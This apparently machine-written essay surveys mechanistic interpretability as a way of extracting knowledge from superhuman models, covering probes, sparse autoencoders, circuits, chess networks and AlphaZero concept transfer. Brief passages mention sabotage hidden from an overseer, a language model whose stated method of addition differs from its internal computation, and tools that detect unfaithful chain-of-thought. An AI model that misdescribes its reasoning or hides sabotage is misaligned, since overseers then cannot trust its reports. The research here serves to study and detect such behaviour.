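# Can mechanistic interpretability extract knowledge from models whose capabilities exceed human ones?

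## The question, the terms and the tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's internal parts and change them to see what happens. Much of this work serves safety, because developers want to know whether an AI system does what they intend. A smaller part aims to extract new knowledge from networks. Some networks now do better than any person at particular tasks, using rules that they learned in training and no programmer wrote. If such a network has picked up a regularity that no scientist knows, researchers might be able to recover it by studying the network's internal parts.

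An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity in a few seconds, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks and abnormal rhythms. In August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London presented a model that uses the same trace to flag heart failure and valve disease, which the test was not designed to detect. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* reports that, in a trial covering 67,000 patients in the United States, the model caught as many as 81% of the people with heart failure and as many as 90% of those with valve disease, from traces in which clinicians cannot see the signs. The trace therefore contains information about these conditions, but a cardiologist cannot learn from the percentages which part of the trace contains it, or how to read an ECG better.

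SleepFM, a model from Stanford, raises the same puzzle on a larger scale. It is a foundation model, which means a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep* (Bai, 2026) reports that SleepFM was trained on nearly 600,000 hours of sleep recordings from 65,000 people, and that it predicts a person's risk of more than 100 conditions from one night's recording. Its C-index for Parkinson's disease is 0.89. The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly ranks who falls ill first, and guessing scores 0.5. "It doesn't explain that to us in English," James Zou, one of its developers, said in an account carried by MedLink. Zou's team has built tools to find out what the model picks up, and is still working on the answer.

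### Superhuman at what?

The word "superhuman" describes a model's ability at a particular task. The ECG model outperforms cardiologists at one task but could not take a patient's history. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives examples of how uneven these abilities are. A language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, beats people at predicting the next piece of a text. Yet in 2023 the best models that handled both images and text struggled to learn how unfamiliar objects with simple lights and shapes worked, which a four-year-old does easily. People have no comparable ability to predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

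A model can outperform people without knowing anything they don't. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Early chess engines relied on computing power. Their programmers gave them human chess knowledge, and they won by examining far more continuations than a grandmaster can, so a grandmaster would learn little from taking one apart. Researchers hope to find machine-unique knowledge, which is useful information that a model has and no person yet has. A high score is only weak evidence that a model has such knowledge.

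### What "extracting knowledge" can mean

People use the phrase for three goals that differ a good deal in difficulty.

One goal is locating, which means finding where inside a model it represents some property, such as a thickened heart valve. Another is reporting, which means getting the model to state what it believes, where "believes" is shorthand for whatever internal state guides its answers. This is hard when the person asking can't observe the facts, a difficulty researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The most demanding goal is understanding, which means giving a person something they can use without the model.

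A researcher can reach one of these goals and miss the others. The ECG model already reports "valve disease", and the cardiologist who acts on the report learns nothing about ECGs. A researcher might locate a pattern of internal activity that separates diseased hearts from healthy ones without knowing what in the heart it corresponds to. Of these goals, understanding can be tested most directly, by taking the model away and seeing whether the person now does better. Schut and colleagues ran such a test with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. In medicine, researchers have looked inside a model that detects Alzheimer's disease for a sign that people could then study.

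What counts as understanding also depends on who needs it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and can't learn this from a map of which pixels activate the network. The paper proposes judging explanations by the decisions they make possible outside interpretability research, a criterion close to the switched-off test.

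### Answers with and without a check

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can accept or reject a proof. A patient whom a model flags as high-risk falls ill or stays well, but the outcome may take years to learn, and treatment can change it.

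Other questions never get such an answer. A government that follows a model's advice on tax policy will not see how the rejected policy would have turned out. A model's overseer, the person or weaker system that must judge its answers, may be unable to find sabotage hidden in a large program, and so cannot check the model's answer that there is none.

When people can check a model's answers, they can rely on its record and treat any explanation of its success as a hypothesis to test. Otherwise, the explanation may be the only reason to accept an answer, so it has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones, and they list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

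A model can give a correct answer for the wrong reasons. Image models, for example, have learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Some of the "knowledge" extracted from such a model would be about how fish are photographed, not about the fish. Testing the rule on a fish in the water would expose the mistake, but in a domain where people cannot check the answers, a similar mistake could last indefinitely.

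### Reading the numbers inside

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which change with the input. Large models have thousands of activations per layer, and none of them are labeled.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though the field still has no satisfactory formal definition. A single neuron, which is one entry in the list, often doesn't correspond to a single feature because it responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of entries, and letting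 the directions overlap a little.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to read off one property. Here is an invented example with three activations instead of thousands. An ECG from an older patient produces the activations (3, 1, 2). From many traces labeled by age, training has arrived at the probe weights (1, 2, −1) and a threshold of 1. The probe multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

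$$(1 \times 3) + (2 \times 1) + (-1 \times 2) = 3$$

Since 3 is above the threshold, the probe outputs "over 65". A younger patient's trace with activations (1, 0, 2) gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the probe outputs "65 or under".

If the probe also predicts age well for new patients, the activations contain information about age in a form that a weighted sum can recover. But training a probe requires labels, so researchers can only probe for a concept that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label. This makes probes less useful for finding things that nobody knows yet.

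Sparse autoencoders get around the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations $a$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once, so for any one input nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction with a nonzero strength is a feature of the original model, possibly one without a name. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which a direction is strongest and guesses what it stands for.

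The reconstruction loses a lot of information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million directions, the model's text prediction fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The lost information isn't random noise, so it could include whatever makes a model superhuman. The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

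### Finding out what the network uses

A network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose that in the invented example the later layers compute a heart-failure score from the same three activations with the weights (2, −1, 0). For the older patient the score is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. Subtracting the probe's weights from the activations changes them from (3, 1, 2) to (2, −1, 3). The probe's sum drops from 3 to −3, so its output changes to "65 or under". The heart-failure score is still 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, so the diagnosis did not depend on age, even though the probe could read age from the activations.

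Such a change to a network's internal parts is called an intervention. In a common version, called patching, researchers run a language model on "the capital of France is" and swap in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If a swap at one place changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that place carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses, and would confirm them with interventions or further probing methods.

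Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, helped develop a method that goes somewhat beyond reading. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how researchers collect pictures of striped things, find the direction that stripes produce in an image model's activations, and then measure whether the model's "zebra" output is sensitive to that direction.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. To find one, researchers choose a task, use interventions to discover which parts matter for it, and try to work out what each part does. They check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the network's behavior, and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits necessary ones. Circuits are the closest these tools come to explaining how a network produces an answer. But a circuit can match the network well on average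 and still match it badly on a particular input. Researchers have also usually chosen tasks simple enough to study, and diagnosing valve disease from an ECG may not be that simple.

### Microscope AI

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described "microscope AI", a proposal that would make extraction the whole purpose of building a model. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those findings to decide what to do, while the model itself would never act. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, compared this with Google Translate. Someone using it as a microscope would want access to all the knowledge of language it has absorbed, rather than the translations an ordinary user wants. In the discussion beneath the post, Olah called Hubinger's summary accurate and credited Nick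 Cammarata with the name and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking.

The claimed safety benefit is that nobody has to deploy an agent, a system that takes actions in the world. Olah expected a much wider range of accidents from agents that learn by trial and reward than from models that only learn to predict. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, made the narrower claim that a model cannot set out to manipulate anyone if it takes no account of what its outputs will cause. Either benefit lasts only as long as people can manage with what they have understood. If the knowledge is more than a person can grasp, people will be tempted to deploy the model after all.

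Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents, and ranked them last of four ways interpretability could help. He also guessed that networks' concepts become clearer as models improve, up to roughly human level, and after that stay clear but turn "quite alien". His evidence was that a better image model had proved easier to interpret than a weaker one. That is thin support for a claim about superhuman systems, and Daniel Filan objected to it when he reviewed the post about a year later. Filan added that strong programs for the board game go had been freely available for a couple of years, but he knew of no new go knowledge gained from examining their internals. He couldn't tell whether anyone had tried hard.

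By 2025 the idea had become more modest and more practical. Sharkey and colleagues present microscope AI as a method of scientific discovery, do not suggest that it might replace agents, and say that current tools already allow versions of it. Their examples include the AlphaZero study, a network that revealed how defendants' faces affect judges' decisions, and another that pointed to unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell makes. The list is broad enough to include a language model that turned psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, which uses the model's output and doesn't require examining its internals. The obstacle they stress is that few people know machine learning, interpretability and a science well enough to recognize a new pattern.

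### What people know and what machines know

Kim draws two overlapping circles, H for what people can represent and M for what a machine can. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both can represent, H − M is what only people can, and M − H is what only the machine can. Kim's example of M − H is move 37 in a 2016 game of go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. The aim, as AIhub reports it, is to enlarge the overlap.

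Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has tried to fit M into M ∩ H. The tools encourage this. A probe starts from a human label, so it searches the overlap. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction from M − H, but the person who names it has only words from H and may settle for the nearest familiar one. A fluent description can therefore hide a concept mismatch, in which a model's internal categories correspond to none that people use.

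Schut and colleagues use "representation" and "knowledge" interchangeably, yet much of what only a machine represents may be useless, or an accident of its data like the fishermen's fingers. They therefore count something as a concept only if it is a unit of knowledge that can help a learner with a task. M − H still includes both concepts that a person could learn and concepts that no person could, and the circles don't show which are which.

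Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest coining new words for machine concepts so that people can refer to them and control them. A new word helps if someone can learn from examples when to apply it. If a concept amounts to a weighted sum of ten thousand points on an ECG, people may be unable to learn it from any number of examples.

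## Algorithms read out of trained networks

Researchers have read complete or nearly complete algorithms out of a few small networks. Each network had learned a task that people already understood, so nobody found out anything new about the task itself. These cases matter because researchers can run such small networks on every possible input and know the right answer each time. Anything that proves hard under these favorable conditions will be harder in a superhuman model.

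### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours wrap around at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time it got those pairs right and did badly on the others, as if it had memorized a table. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. This delayed jump, known as grokking, meant that the network had learned a method.

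The method turns numbers into angles. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right)$$

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go around the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The network does the same for b. It then applies two identities from school trigonometry, which turn the coordinates of two angles into the coordinates of their sum:

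$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

Finally, for each of several frequencies k, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is largest when c is the correct sum. It adds up each candidate's scores and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

With p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) on the circle and 4 sits at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97. This is the position of 2, the correct answer, because 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 2. The candidate c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, while c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7) ≈ 0.62. The candidate c = 1 also scores about 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

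With a single frequency, the neighbors of the right answer score almost as high as it does. At p = 113 and k = 1, they would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), this is why the network runs the same calculation at several frequencies. Adding k = 2 to the small example raises the total for c = 2 to 2, while the best wrong answers get only 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

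The evidence for this account is about as strong as any the field has produced. Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's errors much worse. Keeping only those five cut its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harmful. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described what the middle layer of neurons produces without explaining how the neurons compute it.

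Such structure is also easy to miss. Researchers who trained networks on modular multiplication had reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent lack of pattern to how the researchers had labeled the numbers. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is replaced by its logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to get it. Modulo 7 with base 3, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. With the numbers relabeled this way, the networks' algorithm is much the same as the one for addition. Mathematicians have had logarithms for centuries, so researchers could think of this relabeling, but understanding a superhuman model might require one that nobody has invented.

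### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The clock needs to multiply two inputs together. A transformer can normally do this through its attention mechanism, which also determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. When the team trained a slightly different network, with attention held constant, to add modulo 59, it learned a procedure that nobody had described before.

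They called it the pizza. The network again places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls. The score for a candidate c becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are, so researchers can test for it. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint close to the center.

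When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had never thought of the pizza algorithm would find 75% a respectable fit, even though the clock is the wrong algorithm for this network. The two algorithms may differ less than they seemed to, since *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that work in 2025 brought all the known addition algorithms under a single framework.

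### One task, two complete accounts

Modular addition is a special case of combining two elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, and a network can learn to take two reorderings and output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network turns each reordering into a matrix, or grid of numbers, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate by how nearly it would undo the result. They knew of no earlier description of this algorithm. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores of the network they studied most closely, and deleting the rest did not change its loss. They also found that the families varied between training runs, so a full account of one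 network does not carry over to others trained the same way.

Months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same type of network and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case. In their account, neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. The neuron for a class becomes active only when the answer is certainly outside that class, and enough of these exclusions leave only one possible answer.

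Stander and colleagues supported the sorting account by intervening on trained networks. Each neuron normally outputs zero in place of a negative number, which throws away some of the cases where the answer is outside the class. If the sorting account is right, a neuron that turns negative numbers into positive ones should do better. The team made that change and the networks' loss fell, which the matrix account did not predict. They also argued that the evidence for matrices fitted their own account equally well, apart from some that they could not reproduce.

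A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found both accounts incomplete. Their paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the neurons fit both descriptions at once, and that neither description specifies exactly how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They also repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the sorting account could not hold, and the results still supported it. An intervention that turns out as predicted is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than one might think, though a failed prediction can still refute one. General proofs address the separate question of whether explanations can be unique even in principle.

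### Letting a proof decide

Both teams had a tiny network and a century of relevant mathematics, yet people still had to argue over whose account was better. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical test to replace such arguments. Without understanding a network, the only way to prove its accuracy is to run it on every input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a good lower bound on its accuracy with much less work.

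They tried this on 151 small networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. The networks give far more weight to larger numbers and copy whatever gets the most weight. The proofs traded certainty against effort:

| What the proof uses | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; runs every input | 99.9% | about 2⁴⁷ |
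| The network's division into separate pathways | 95.3% | about 2²⁵ |
| More of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The middle proof takes roughly four million times less computation than running everything and loses less than five percentage points. The proof that takes the least computation loses much more, because the explanation does not match the networks exactly and the proof must allow for the worst case at every mismatch.

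Wu and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate explanations of the reordering networks. Their program takes a network and an explanation, and builds an idealized network that follows the explanation perfectly. It then calculates how far the right answer's score is above the runner-up's in the idealized network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation cannot inflate the result, since it only makes the real network differ more from the idealized one.

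For 100 networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects, the sorting account guaranteed an accuracy of 0%, although their actual accuracy was essentially perfect. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and checking it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. The team inspected these and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, so the test had exposed gaps in the team's own account.

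*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The method is less impartial when an explanation fails. People have to translate the explanation into a proof, and a clumsy translation can give a poor bound for a decent explanation, as Wu and colleagues concede about their treatment of the sorting account. Poor bounds are a bigger problem in larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained deviations can soon reduce a guarantee to nothing when they are assumed to combine in the most damaging way.

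A further obstacle for superhuman models is that these proofs bound accuracy against a formal definition of the right answer. Such definitions are often available in mathematics, but a cardiologist cannot write one that specifies which patients will develop heart failure.

### From a network to a Python program

People worked out all the explanations so far by examining weights and testing ideas. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this work for very small networks. Their system, MIPS, trains a network on a task and converts what the network has learned into Python code, without drawing on human-written code.

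MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running internal state. It looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then rewrites that network's weights in a simpler equivalent form. It then collects the internal states and checks whether they fall into clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. For a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Labeling the states this way turns the network's behavior into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

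MIPS produced a program with perfect accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The 62 tasks exclude any that the networks failed to learn perfectly, because the team wanted to measure extraction rather than learning. So extraction failed about half the time, even though the networks had learned the tasks perfectly and the tasks were simple ones that the team had written itself. MIPS also relies on internal states that lie on a regular grid and can therefore be converted to whole numbers, and nothing suggests that a model reading ECGs stores what it has learned about the heart in this form.

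### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and plays at close to grandmaster level while processing each position only once. The team investigated whether it relies on rules of thumb or has learned to consider future moves internally.

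They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each has one winning line: a move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for the follow-up move at the square where it would land. A probe using these activations identified the follow-up with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

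Interventions showed that the network uses this information. The team replaced the activations on the follow-up move's landing square with ones from a slightly altered position. On average, this weakened the network's preference for the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding squares directly tied to the first move or to the alteration, the most influential other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of some 1.5 million attention weights to zero was enough for a fall from 50% to 18%. That weight carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square.

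This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but it falls well short of the explanation researchers have for modular addition. Jenner and colleagues could not say exactly how the look-ahead works, and they had picked positions where it was likely to matter. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of it as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the signal there is faint. Cruz also found that the network weighs alternative lines and that its internal workings differ between types of position, so an explanation of the whole network would have to cover all of them.

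Even a correctly identified algorithm may not determine what a network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Some of these moves led to checkmate shortly afterward. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers overrode it with a safer move. In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice. Shifting the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

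This is encouraging for extracting knowledge, because a network can contain a better answer than the one it gives, and someone who looks inside might find it. But Sandmann and colleagues already knew the solutions to their puzzles. Across whole games, the full network has a rating of about 2270, compared with 1670 when it is stopped one layer early, so an observer without an answer key who saw a move appear and vanish would usually be right to ignore it. The network's estimate of who is winning might help such an observer recognize the better move. In 97% of the puzzles with a lost solution, this estimate favored the position after the winning move over the position after the move the network chose.

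### Tracing circuits in language models

Language models are far larger than Leela's network and have no single task. The most ambitious attempt to follow their computations is circuit tracing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2025. It starts by building a stand-in for the model, which *WASD* (2026) describes as behaving approximately like the original but with units that more often represent a single feature each. These units come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

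Researchers then run the model on one prompt and freeze the remaining complicated parts of the network at their values for that prompt, as described in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that handle images. A feature's contribution to another feature is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1. The result is a graph of which features affected which others on the way to the output. Researchers delete the negligible links, and human experts work out what the remaining graph means.

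*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. One of the successes was the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

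The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, probably from explanations that people had written. The mismatch is harmless for a sum, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn a superhuman model's methods by asking about them, because the model may describe the nearest human method instead of its own. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for such mismatches. It builds graphs for selected sentences of a model's written reasoning and checks where they disagree with the text. A disagreement might still come from an error in the stand-in, which only approximates the model.

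Other recent work has found more orderly arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses one decimal addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, whereas research on small networks might suggest separate clocks, with twelve positions for months and seven for weekdays. The paper argues that such a finding justifies trusting the model on sums it has never seen, provided that the mechanism stays in use and controls the output. The forgotten chess moves show why that condition matters. However, Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb and no general algorithm.

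Nobody yet knows what fraction of a large language model any method explains. The figure of a quarter is the share of prompts on which researchers felt they had learned something, and Anthropic acknowledged that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Compact proofs could provide a stricter measure, but so far they have worked only on networks small enough to test on every input. The decimal mechanism in Llama accounts for one narrow skill among the model's thousands. The explained share is therefore small, and nobody has shown that it includes the parts responsible for superhuman performance.

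## Teaching grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

Researchers may be able to learn something from a network without explaining all of it, since one new idea that a person can use would be enough. AlphaZero is a promising place to look because it taught itself chess and reliably beats the best human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for chess concepts that people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters. This is the only experiment so far in which knowledge taken from a superhuman network's activations has measurably changed what people can do on their own.

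### Familiar concepts in the early layers

An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), looked for concepts that people already have. The team ran positions from 100,000 recorded games through AlphaZero's network and trained probes on the activations of every layer. Each probe was trained to predict a human concept, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. Some of the concepts came from formulas in Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the team programmed 116 more.

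The probes recovered many of these concepts at least in part, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The team also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that worked best were close to the values that people give the pieces. AlphaZero had independently learned much of what people know, so Kim's two circles overlap substantially in chess.

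The same results suggested looking for something new in the later layers. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy rose through roughly the first ten of the 20 layers and then leveled off or fell. The later layers were therefore either choosing a move or computing something that wasn't on the team's list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without using labels, and they had no explanation for most of those from the later layers. They ended by asking whether anyone could learn something new from the network. Several of them then worked on the grandmaster study.

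### A vector for a plan

Like Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero combines a network with a search that revises the network's choice of move. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a plan over several moves, so they used both the network and the search.

To choose positions, Schut and colleagues (2023, preprint) took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% in games between them. They kept the 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero learned whatever explains these disagreements late in training, so people are less likely to know it already than something it learned on the way to beginner level.

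For each position, the team compared the line of play that the search chose with worse lines, some branching off at the first move and others a few moves later. If AlphaZero's scores for two lines were about equal, the team dropped the pair, because the choice between them could have been arbitrary.

The remaining pairs went into an optimization problem. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations after $t$ moves of a worse one. The candidate concept is the vector $v$ that solves

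$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

The optimization minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which pushes most of them to zero, so the vector depends on few activations. The inequality requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every step. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

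This invented example has three activations and two steps. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so the example also requires the preferred line to score higher by at least 1.

| | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| After two moves | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |

The vectors (0, −1, −1) and (0.5, 0, 0) both meet the requirement. With (0, −1, −1), the preferred line scores −3 against −4 for the other line after one move, and −1 against −2 after two. With (0.5, 0, 0), the scores are 1.5 against 0.5, then 2 against 1. The method chooses (0.5, 0, 0) because the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 2. The candidate concept is whatever the first activation measures, which nobody yet knows.

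One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, but a line of play supplies only a few comparisons. Some vector with that many entries will nearly always fit those comparisons, so finding one is very weak evidence of a concept. The team expected many of the vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

A vector can also fit without influencing AlphaZero's play. The preprint by Schut and colleagues addresses this with an amplification test, which strengthens a concept by pushing the network's activations along the concept's vector. The test used concepts that people had already labeled, so researchers knew in advance what effect to look for. It bears on the method in general but gives no direct evidence about the unlabeled vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles.

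### Two filters

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the team collected positions, called prototypes, in which the preferred line scored higher on the vector than a worse line at every step. They split the prototypes at random into training and test sets. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The team trained it to imitate the teacher on the training prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the test prototypes.

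Students learned quickly from prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, they agreed with the teacher as often as a version of AlphaZero that had trained for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. A comparison group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. However, the students who studied prototypes also did better than the comparison group on random positions, so the prototypes may simply have taught chess better in general, regardless of the concept they shared.

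This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule that a student had to start below 20% agreement. Many of the rejected vectors may have failed because no version of AlphaZero qualified as a student, so the figure does not show how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

The second filter selected for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The team ran 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

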